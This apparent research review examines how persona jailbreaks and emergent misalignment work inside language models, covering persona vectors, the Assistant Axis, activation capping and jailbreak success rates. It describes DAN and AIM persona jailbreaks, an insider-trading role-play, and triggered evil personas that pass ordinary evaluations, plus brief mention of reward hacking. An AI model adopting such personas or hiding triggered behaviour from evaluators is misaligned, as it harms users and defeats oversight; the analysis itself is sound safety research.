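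The attachment account must also explain a result in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, and none of the characters' answers matched those of models trained on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample, but the result suggests that training on insecure code does more than replace the Assistant with a recognisable villain.

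### Did pre-training create the features?

There is good evidence that the relevant directions exist before harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for them in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without an SAE. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker.

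Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones changed nothing. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so this method is not a practical safeguard yet.

Nadaf used a post-trained model, so his result doesn't show which stage of training created the directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions appear early in the pre-training of the open model OLMo-3 7B, which is more direct evidence that they originate in pre-training.

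If the features come from pre-training text, developers might be able to prevent misalignment by changing that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried this with four models, including one pre-trained on filtered data and one pre-trained on data with extra text about aligned behaviour. The changes affected how the models behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The study concerned text about AI, so it does not rule out an effect from removing stories about villains. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to test that, but the variety of pages that activate their features suggests that a filter would have to remove a lot of ordinary writing.

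## Evil persona vectors and successful jailbreaks

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features that researchers then have to name. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that starts with a named trait, such as evil. Researchers describe the trait in a sentence or two, and a mostly automatic procedure finds a direction for it in the model's activations, called a persona vector. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to compare successful jailbreaks with failed requests.

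### Building an evil vector

Chen and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). The procedure has five steps:

1. Claude writes five pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), 40 questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite.
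2. The model answers 20 of the questions under every prompt. The researchers keep the other 20 for later tests.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers discard answers that do not match their prompt, such as a kind answer to an evil prompt.
4. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer and take the difference in means between the two sets, which gives one vector per layer.
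5. They steer the model with each layer's vector and choose the layer where the trait increases most.

One of the questions is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A model can refuse to play an evil character when it answers, and including such refusals would dilute the evil vector, so the vector comes only from evil answers the model gave.

A prompt that tells a chatbot to be evil is similar to a persona jailbreak, so the evil vector is roughly the average internal effect of evil persona prompts that worked. We should therefore expect jailbreaks with an evil character to move a model along this vector. Testing whether successful ones move it further than failed ones is more informative than testing whether they move it at all.

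The procedure fails if the model always refuses to be evil. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, had this problem with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They took the vector from a public version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original. At the best setting, the original model's answers averaged an evil score of 61.61. The scores varied so widely (±44.42) that most answers were probably either very evil or not evil at all. Sometimes the model began to reason towards a harmful answer and then returned to its safety policy.

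Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b grade its own answers, and they ran no control that steered with random vectors of the same length. Their result still suggests that a model can have an evil direction that the standard procedure misses because the model refuses.

### Predicting the answer from the prompt

Chen and colleagues tested whether a persona vector can predict the model's behaviour before it starts to answer. They elicited each trait using either eight system prompts, which ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, or prompts containing up to 20 example answers that displayed it. They projected the activation at the last prompt token onto the vector and compared the result with the average trait score of the answers that followed.

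With system prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.83, so the projection accounted for 56% to 69% of the variation in trait scores. Prompts with examples gave broadly similar results.

Much of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt. Among prompts of the same type, the correlations were more modest. A small invented example shows how this can happen. The first number in each pair is the projection, and the second is the trait score:

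- Discouraging prompts: (1, 10), (2, 10), (1, 20), (2, 20)
- Encouraging prompts: (7, 80), (8, 80), (7, 90), (8, 90)

Within each group, the projection does not predict the score. Across all eight points, the correlation is 0.98 because the encouraging prompts have both higher projections and higher scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that persona vectors can detect clear, explicit changes caused by prompts but may be less reliable for subtle ones.

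Predicting jailbreak success is closer to the harder task of distinguishing between similar prompts. A company that already knows a user has sent a DAN-type prompt needs to know whether that particular prompt will work. A high correlation across very different prompts does not show that the evil persona vector can be used to predict this.

Detecting what a prompt asks for is also easier than predicting what the model will do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote system prompts that expressed a trait at levels from 1 to 5, and persona-vector scores varied linearly with the level. This shows that the vectors reflect the instructions, but not that they predict the model's answers.

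The vectors may also work less well once the model has adopted a different persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on which persona it is playing. An evil vector that works well on the ordinary Assistant could therefore measure evil less accurately in a model already playing DAN.

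### Models trained to be evil

Su and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning can give a model a lasting character that prompts later bring out. They took ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance from Wang and colleagues' data, and GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers per subject in the voice of an evil assistant. In one answer, the assistant encourages a user with a sore ankle to let it get worse. The researchers made similar datasets for sycophantic and hallucinating assistants, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the data.

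To measure how strongly a model showed each character, they used Chen and colleagues' trait score. The judge model gives a probability p(s) to every whole-number score s from 0 to 100, and the trait score is the weighted average:

trait score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to 80, 0.2 to 60, and the remaining 0.2 to non-numeric replies, the trait score is (0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 60)/0.8 = 75. Su and colleagues excluded an answer when the total probability of numeric replies was below 0.25.

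Training on evil answers made both models give evil answers to questions outside the training subject, but barely changed their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on incorrect advice lowered their MMLU scores and produced almost no misalignment. Su and colleagues conclude that the character expressed in the training answers matters more than the errors. This difference may be partly due to their data, because harmful advice made the same Llama model misaligned in the University of Bonn study.

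They also trained models to turn evil only on cue, which they call a persona switch. In the training set, 500 questions began with a short trigger and had evil answers, and another 500 had no trigger and normal answers. The models' evil scores stayed near the baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it. One of the triggers named the evil persona, so a model trained on it could partly be following an instruction, but others were unrelated words.

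The researchers then tried what they call persona-aligned jailbreaks. These prompts appeal to the character the model has learned, without explicitly asking it to play a role or break its rules. The prompt for the evil character, for example, flatters the model as superior and above morality. They tested the models on 100 malicious instructions and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful content. The table shows the success rates.

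| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the character | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, persona switch with trigger | 89% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on the character | 81% | 45% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, persona switch with trigger | 95% | 44% | 88% |

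Without the trigger, the persona-switch models refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests. An ordinary evaluation could therefore miss the hidden character completely.

The prompts had almost no effect on the original models, so the fine-tuning clearly made a large difference, but it is less clear that malice was responsible. The Qwen model trained to make things up was as easy to jailbreak as the evil one, which fits the earlier finding that a merely drunk persona weakens refusals. However, the judge checked only whether an answer contained harmful content, not whether its instructions would work, which matters especially for a model trained to invent facts. Su and colleagues also did not report the same test on a model fine-tuned on correct advice, so part of the increase in successful jailbreaks could come from fine-tuning of any kind.

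### Successful jailbreaks and failed requests

Su and colleagues looked for the evil character inside Qwen2.5-14B models that they had fine-tuned on the health questions. They built an evil vector with Chen and colleagues' method and projected the average activation over each response onto it.

In the evil model, successful persona-aligned jailbreaks had much higher projections than failed direct requests, which stayed near the baseline. In the persona-switch model, projections were high for successful jailbreaks with the trigger and near the baseline for failed requests without it. Su and colleagues graph these differences but do not state the values. They conclude that successful jailbreaks selectively activate the evil representation, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

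The comparison does not show that the projection is related to success, because the successful and failed cases also used different prompts. The invented projections below illustrate what two explanations would predict.

| Prompt and outcome | Projection depends on the prompt | Projection depends on success | Did Su and colleagues compare it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-aligned, succeeded | 8 | 8 | Yes |
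| Persona-aligned, failed | 8 | 1 | No |
| Direct, succeeded | 1 | 8 | No |
| Direct, failed | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Both explanations predict the same values for the two cases that Su and colleagues compared. Failed persona-aligned jailbreaks would help distinguish between the explanations, and the researchers probably had some. If the model they analyzed had the 81% success rate in their results, about 19 of its 100 persona-aligned requests failed.

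Another problem is that they measured the projection during the response. A successful jailbreak produces harmful text, while a failed one usually produces a refusal. The evil vector comes from activations on evil answers, so a high projection may show only that the model was writing something malicious. Chen and colleagues' measurement at the last prompt token avoids this problem because the model has not written anything at that point.

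The fine-tuning also makes the result hard to apply to ordinary models. GPT-5 wrote the evil training answers under an instruction to be malicious, similar to the system prompts used to define the evil vector. A prompt that elicits the trained behavior should therefore increase the projection onto that vector almost by design. A persona jailbreak might make a model without this fine-tuning comply in the voice of a careless or matter-of-fact character, with little movement along the evil vector.

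### Tests on unmodified models

A better experiment would use an original chat model and combine one persona prompt with many harmful requests. Researchers would run each request several times and record how often the model complied. The activation at the last prompt token is the same on every run, so they could compare its projection onto the evil vector with the compliance rate across requests. They would also need to subtract the projection for the same request without the persona, because some requests sound more evil than others.

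The evil persona vector would help predict jailbreak success only if the persona prompt increased the projection of the model's activations onto the vector more for requests that succeeded more often. Suppressing the vector would then test whether it contributes to the harmful answers.

Su and colleagues' prompts are unsuitable for studying successful jailbreaks because they almost never worked on the original models. The amoral AI persona AIM, which still works on many open-weight models, would be a better choice.

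Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used a design close to this one in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They put harmful requests into four role-play prompts and gave them to four open-weight models without fine-tuning the models. For each role-play prompt, they separated the requests that the model stopped refusing from those it still refused.

They also wrote a harmless version of every harmful request and measured the average difference in activations between the two versions. In the later layers, just before the response, role play reduced this difference along its usual direction to 9–14% of its normal strength for requests the model no longer refused, and to 26–30% for requests it still refused. These results come from the three models that had enough of both outcomes to compare.

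Unlike Su and colleagues' comparison, this one keeps the type of prompt the same. The requests still differ between the two groups, and those the model kept refusing may have been more obviously harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues also measured the model's response to harmful requests, but did not use an evil vector. Their role-play prompts present the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a simulated attack or historical research, none of which requires a villain. If models complied with these prompts without their activations moving along the evil vector, this would show that role-play jailbreaks can work without an evil character.

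Two other studies also used unmodified models. Lu and colleagues tested persona jailbreaks but measured distance from the Assistant persona rather than activation of an evil persona vector. Researchers at Google DeepMind steered a model with vectors for how it represented the user. When they subtracted the vector for a selfish user, the model answered 52% of adversarial requests. Adding descriptions of the user to the prompt tended to cause refusals instead, so steering and prompting can have very different effects even for the same trait.

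None of these studies compares evil-vector projections for successful and failed persona jailbreaks in an unmodified model. Zeng and colleagues showed that an evil vector can change the answers of an unmodified model, gpt-oss-20b, but they did not test jailbreaks.

### The evil vector during pre-training

A persona prompt could activate an evil direction in an unmodified model only if that direction already existed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* provides evidence that it forms very early in pre-training. The researchers looked for persona vectors at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B. Because base models do not reliably follow system prompts, the researchers described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind and had the model continue sentences about what Alex would do.

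An evil vector extracted after 0.22% of pre-training already worked. The direction may have formed earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text about an evil character. The evil vector's steering effect levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pre-training.

The early vectors were rough versions of the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (an angle of more than 70 degrees). Adding an early evil vector to the finished chat model still made it more evil. Post-training weakened this effect but did not remove it, and most of the weakening happened during a stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

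This persistence was less clear in a second model, Apertus-8B. Its evil vector already worked at the earliest available point, 1.4% of the way through pre-training. But evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, late in pre-training, had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

The researchers also compared evil vectors built from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. In the fully pre-trained OLMo-3, these vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5, yet almost all increased evil on all three kinds of test. The vector from descriptions raised the average evil score by 7 to 22 points out of 100, from a baseline below 2. Using a different judge model to select the answers changed the vectors much less, with similarities of at least 0.93 between matching vectors.

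A jailbreak could therefore bring out a malicious character that one evil vector detects and another largely misses. So in any future test on unmodified models, a low projection on a single evil vector would be weak evidence that the model was not playing an evil character.

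## Movement away from the Assistant persona during a jailbreak

A model that starts to answer as a villain may also stop answering as the Assistant, and either change could make it more willing to help with harmful requests. The toxic persona feature and the evil vector concern only the shift toward a villain, while Lu and colleagues studied the shift away from the Assistant. They found a direction, the Assistant Axis, that runs from the average role-played character to the default Assistant persona, and tested persona jailbreaks on models that could not move away from the Assistant along it.

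### Mapping 275 characters

The researchers worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. For the default Assistant, the models answered the same questions with either no system prompt or an instruction to be themselves.

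A judge model labelled each role answer as fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI) or out of character. Lu and colleagues discarded the out-of-character answers and averaged the activations over the tokens of the rest. This gave one or two vectors per role, for a total of 377 to 463 vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out, each at right angles to the others. In all three models, the direction with the most spread had roles like evaluator, analyst and consultant at one end and roles like bard, ghost and trickster at the other. Each role's position along this direction was also similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

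The default Assistant was almost at the end of this first direction but fairly typical of the roles on the next nine. On a scale where the roles span 0 to 1, it was 0.03 from the edge on the first direction and at least 0.27 from either edge on the others. Together, all the persona directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on real chats. The rest probably reflects what the answers were about and how the models worded them.

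### The Assistant Axis

The axis itself is a difference in means, calculated separately at every layer:

a = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the fully in-character role vectors)

At the middle layer, the difference-in-means direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal direction in all three models. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference in means because the first principal direction may be unrelated to the Assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, the first principal direction did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

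The traits closest to the Assistant end of the axis include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those at the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. A low projection therefore suggests a theatrical persona at least as much as a malicious one.

A low projection can show that a model has moved, but it is also ambiguous about whether the Assistant faded, another character appeared, or both. Suppose activations had two entries, one for how strongly the Assistant is present and one for how strongly some other character is. The default Assistant is (4, 0) and the average role is (1, 3), so the axis points along (1, −1). One prompt weakens the Assistant without adding a character, giving (1, 0). Another adds a character and leaves the Assistant at full strength, giving (4, 3). Both have the same projection, 1/√2 or about 0.71, compared with 2.83 for the default.

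Part of the axis probably predates post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the completions included more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. The role vectors of Gemma's base and chat versions were also nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because both versions processed the same answers, all written by the chat version.

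### Steering during persona jailbreaks

To test the axis on jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions, covering 44 categories of harm, from a dataset that Shah and colleagues built in 2023. Each persona prompt casts the model as someone likely to help with that kind of harm, for example an embittered tutor who encourages cheating. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the questions. A judge model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

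The researchers then steered the models at a middle layer on every token. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, but it increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was cast as a violent environmental extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested sabotage without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with steering.

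Steering away from the Assistant made harmful answers slightly more common, until the steering became strong enough to degrade the text, while steering toward it made them less common. If steering only confused the models, it would be unlikely to have opposite effects in the two directions, so these results are good evidence that the axis affects how often persona jailbreaks succeed.

The increase may have been small because the jailbreaks had already changed the models' character. A separate test supports this. It used 50 harmless roles, such as economist and debugger, that the models normally play while still calling themselves AI. Steering away from the Assistant made them more likely to stop identifying as AI. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often became a nonhuman entity with a new name, while Llama was equally likely to become human or nonhuman.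 Moving away from the Assistant seems to make a model more likely to become whoever the prompt describes, which adds little if the prompt has already succeeded.

### Angels and demons

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether leaving the Assistant persona is enough to make a model harmful, regardless of which distant character it adopts. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 roles and one of ten unrelated questions, giving 2,750 different openings. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The researchers projected the activations from the first answer onto the axis and compared the result with the share of harmful answers in the second turn.

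Models that had moved further from the Assistant in the first turn gave more harmful answers in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance along the axis accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Among distant characters, how often they did so depended on the character. The demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

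This design avoids a problem in Su and colleagues' comparison, where the projection came from the harmful text itself. Here the researchers took the measurement before the model saw the harmful question. The result is still only a correlation, because the role prompt remains in the conversation and could affect the second answer independently of the axis. For example, a prompt to be a demon moves the model away from the Assistant and also more or less tells it to do harm.

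Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes it possible for the model to take on harmful traits. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary for general readers, similarly notes that some personas far from the Assistant comply with harmful requests and others do not. The axis and the evil vector may therefore be more useful together. The axis could show that a model has stopped being the Assistant, and the evil vector should then distinguish a harmful persona, such as a demon, from a harmless one, such as an angel.

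### An insider-trading jailbreak, turn by turn

Lu and colleagues also followed one persona jailbreak through a whole conversation with Qwen. The user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps clients with insider trading. Qwen accepted the role, and its projection started far from the Assistant's normal range. Over the next turns, the model consistently supplied the unethical information the user asked for.

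Among the user's other questions, the projection fell after one about the broker's background, which required Qwen to invent a life story, and rose after one about how a hobby trader should do research, which required an explanation. After enough questions that called for explanations, the projection was back in the Assistant's range, although the user had never withdrawn the role. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

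The researchers' larger set of conversations suggests why ordinary questions had this effect. Across 15,000 messages from simulated users, the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis in its reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. A model's position depends mostly on what the user has just asked. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away even without a jailbreak. The influence of the latest message would also explain why DAN users complained that the character kept slipping.

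The passport result is harder to interpret. Qwen still complied half the time after its position had returned to normal, so a normal position does not guarantee that it will refuse as usual. The passport question also differed from the earlier ones, and Qwen might have been more reluctant to answer it at any point in the conversation. A fairer test would be to ask the same harmful question before and after the ordinary ones.

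### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every activation, even normal ones, and Anthropic warns that this could damage a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold τ.

The formula follows from what adding a vector does to a projection. Let v be the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and let ⟨h, v⟩ be the projection of the activation h onto it. Adding c · v to h raises the projection by exactly c, because ⟨v, v⟩ = 1. If the projection is below τ, the missing amount is τ − ⟨h, v⟩, so adding that much of v brings it up to τ. If the projection is already at τ or above, nothing needs to change. One expression covers both cases:

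h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5, the activation (1, 3) has a projection of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, which is 2 too low. The minimum is −2, so the new activation is (1, 3) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 4.6), and its projection is 1.32 + 3.68 = 5. The activation (3, 6) has a projection of 6.6, so the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. In both cases, the parts of the activation at right angles to the axis, such as the subject of the conversation, stay the same at that layer.

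This operation sets a minimum, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls it a floor and uses "cap" only for an upper limit.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues looked at projections from 912,000 answers by the default Assistant and by other characters. They tried four percentiles of these projections and got the best results with the 25th, which was close to the Assistant's average. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

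With these settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives a lower figure of roughly 50%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved their scores. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

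These are relative reductions, and many jailbreaks still worked. A model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would do so for about 32% after a 60% reduction. The researchers also chose the settings based on results from these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the figures may slightly overstate how well the method works.

Capping must slightly change many ordinary answers, because many fall just below a threshold set near the Assistant's average. Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged, and the benchmark scores suggest that these small changes do little harm.

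Capping comes closest so far to directly testing how persona jailbreaks work. Wang and colleagues never suppressed feature #10 during a jailbreak, but Lu and colleagues blocked the model's movement away from the Assistant during one, which eliminated more than half of the harmful answers. This is strong evidence that a model's position on the axis affects whether it answers harmfully. The evidence that jailbreaks work by lowering that position is weaker, because holding a model at the Assistant end might make its answers more harmless even if the jailbreak worked in some other way.

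The harmful answers that remained may depend on other directions. Zhong and Li, for instance, built a vector for a compliant persona and concluded that it is distinct from both the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction.

### A replication in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, close to the 0.969 between two of their own English runs, so the axis does not depend on the exact list of roles.

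Another test of steering used a different jailbreak, the amoral AI persona AIM, translated into nine languages and combined with 315 unsafe requests in each. Without steering, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%.

The pattern matches what Lu and colleagues found. A ceiling effect is a less likely explanation for the small increase, because Qwen was refusing or giving less useful answers to nearly half of the requests and had plenty of room to become more harmful. Once a persona prompt is in place, moving the model further from the Assistant persona seems to add little to the prompt's effect, while moving it back removes much of that effect.

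The axis is less stable across languages. Its similarity to the English version ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise explains only part of this, since two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. Translation errors could explain some of the rest, because a language model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them. The differences had little effect on steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant, a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English one.

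The differences between languages matter more for capping. English was the only language in which Qwen's normal state was above the threshold that Lu and colleagues had set for English. In the other 30, capping would alter the average ordinary answer, and the change would be largest in languages with the least text. Qwen's normal state in those languages is closer to the role-playing end of the English axis, which might help explain why jailbreaks often work better in them, as a persona prompt would not have to move the model as far.

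### OpenAI's assistant persona feature

The Assistant Axis combines two changes: moving away from the Assistant and moving toward a new character. SAE features can separate them because the Assistant and the new character can have different features. In GPT-4o, the obvious pair is #10, the toxic persona feature, and #−1, the assistant persona feature, whose activity fell most in models that had become misaligned.

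OpenAI gives several reasons for the name. In web documents, #−1 is most active on instructional and explanatory text, which resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. In conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active feature. It is slightly active on the name "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and on the word "you" in the user's message. When GPT-4o answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as the user, #−1 ranked ninth among the features that were more active in the assistant's answers.

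The effects of steering suggest that #−1 represents more than the format of a chat. Adding the feature made answers clear, neutral and practical, and it was the only feature that repaired misaligned models without making their answers less coherent. Without this evidence, #−1 could be read as representing only the chat format, because the marker appears before every answer.

Removing #−1 did not make a normal model malicious. Lu and colleagues similarly found that moving a model away from the Assistant does little harm by itself, although moving it towards the Assistant prevents many harmful answers. A successful persona jailbreak may therefore need a new character with harmful traits as well as a weakened Assistant.

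OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona involves suppressing the default one, but its evidence comes from fine-tuning, not prompts. Measuring the villain feature (#10) and the Assistant feature (#−1) together on DAN-type prompts would show whether the first rises as the second falls. If #−1 stayed high, the model would be adding a villain persona without suppressing the Assistant.

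### Immersive Simulation Mode

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, made a comparison of this kind with harmless characters. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, when it answered as the Assistant, when it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and when it wrote a story. Most of the 42,500 prompts expressed one of 25 emotions, such as anger or relief, because the researchers expected emotional conversations to bring out the differences between speakers.

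Researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at three layers and kept features that were active in many samples but not equally active in every setting. To find out what each feature does, they steered the model with it in both directions and had a judge model describe the changes.

Two features at an early layer, #4360 and #133, separated the Assistant from everything else. Adding them made the model write as the character, with more literary language and more of the character's mannerisms, a state Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. Subtracting them made the answers read like the Assistant describing or attempting a character. The researchers found a feature with the same effects, #101460, in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each feature was active at least once.

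| Feature | Assistant | Four personas | Story on request | Continuing a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma #4360 | 7.7% | 90.8–100% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Gemma #133 | 4.3% | 45–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama #101460 | 0% | 99.8–100% | 100% | 85.8% |

The 45% figure is for the English teacher, whose style is closest to the Assistant's. Feature #4360 seems to respond mainly to the request for a story, since it was rarely active when the model continued one. Feature #133 stays active while a character is speaking.

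Most features for the Assistant's own traits stayed active when the models played a character, which suggests that the character did not simply replace the Assistant. In Gemma, features for habits such as reassuring the user and offering help were active in an average of 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, including the dog. The averages for Llama's features for the Assistant's traits and identity were similar, at 74% and 56%.

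These figures suggest that role play adds immersion and a character's style while only partly weakening the Assistant persona. In the two-number example, the model would move from (4, 0) to something like (3, 3), rather than to (0, 3). If much of the Assistant persona remained active throughout the insider-trading case, that would help explain why a few ordinary questions brought it back.

Danilov and colleagues' result may not apply to jailbreaks, which they did not test. A janitor or a friendly dog has good reason to comfort the user, unlike an amoral AI. DAN-type prompts also often explicitly tell the model to stop being ChatGPT, which none of the four role prompts did. A persona jailbreak could therefore suppress far more of the Assistant persona than these harmless roles did.

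In stories, the features for the Assistant's traits were active in 2.2% of samples or less. This makes persona jailbreaks harder to distinguish from fictional pretexts, because a model writing a crime scene may be at least as immersed as one playing a role. However, the contrast with role play is partly a product of the method. The researchers discarded features that were about equally active in all settings, so any Assistant features that stay active during stories would have been excluded.

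The model can also become immersed without being asked to play a character. Gemma's feature #133 was active in 23% of Assistant samples for the prompt type that best expressed stress, and in 16.2% for the type that best expressed anger. In these cases, the model sometimes added stage directions or took on a theatrical tone. The researchers then ran 12 emotional and 12 neutral ten-turn conversations with each model. In the emotional conversations, Gemma was immersed from the first reply, while Llama's immersion started at zero and reached the level of its role-play answers by the fourth turn. Neither model became immersed in the neutral conversations. This resembles the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations, so the new features may be part of what the Assistant Axis measures.

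Immersion did not stop Llama from refusing. The model kept repeating safety refusals in three of its 12 emotional conversations. Three cases are few, but they fit the other evidence that leaving the Assistant's usual manner is not enough for a jailbreak. To test whether leaving it is necessary, researchers could subtract the immersion features while a model processes a DAN-type prompt.

### Reasoning models and long sessions

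Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight models, none of which was at the frontier when the study appeared in January 2026. All three are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, while many newer models activate only some. None reasoned before answering, since the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The axis is a straight line, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may represent parts of its character in ways that no single line can capture.

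Reasoning could either weaken or strengthen a persona jailbreak. A chain of thought can return the model to the Assistant persona before it answers in character. It can also move the model further into the character, as when the retrained o3-mini mentioned DAN in its reasoning and then recommended crimes.

The evidence on reasoning models so far is indirect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* applies caps and floors to every token of a model's reasoning, so the technique can be applied to a chain of thought. But the paper uses other directions and targets reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

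*ContextEcho* (2026) covers far more models, 23 frontier models from ten organisations, but only their outward behaviour. During long agentic coding sessions, some drifted substantially from their usual identity and tone, and others hardly at all. Both groups included reasoning and non-reasoning models, so reasoning did not reliably prevent drift.

Lu and colleagues had found that coding conversations kept models close to the Assistant, but their conversations lasted at most 15 turns. The sessions in *ContextEcho* were much longer, which may explain the different result. Summarising the conversation history to shorten it did not reliably undo the drift, but a single message reminding the model of its role largely did, much as ordinary questions had restored the Assistant in Qwen. None of this involved jailbreaks, and *ContextEcho* did not measure activations, so it is unclear whether the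 frontier models were moving along anything like the Assistant Axis.

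## What persona prompts do to refusal, compared with other jailbreaks

Activation capping, which keeps a model near the Assistant persona, prevents many harmful answers, though steering towards the Assistant rarely makes the model refuse outright. Other researchers have measured how jailbreaks weaken refusal itself. Their methods can be used to compare persona prompts with pretexts, encoded requests and machine-optimised strings.

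### Competing objectives and the refusal direction

Developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these objectives conflict when someone gives instructions for a harmful task. Chowdhury and colleagues credit Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) with the idea that jailbreaks exploit this conflict. The idea fits DAN well, because the prompt tells the model to stay in character, which it can do only by giving up its refusals. Wei and colleagues also proposed that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can read, an explanation that fits encoded requests better.

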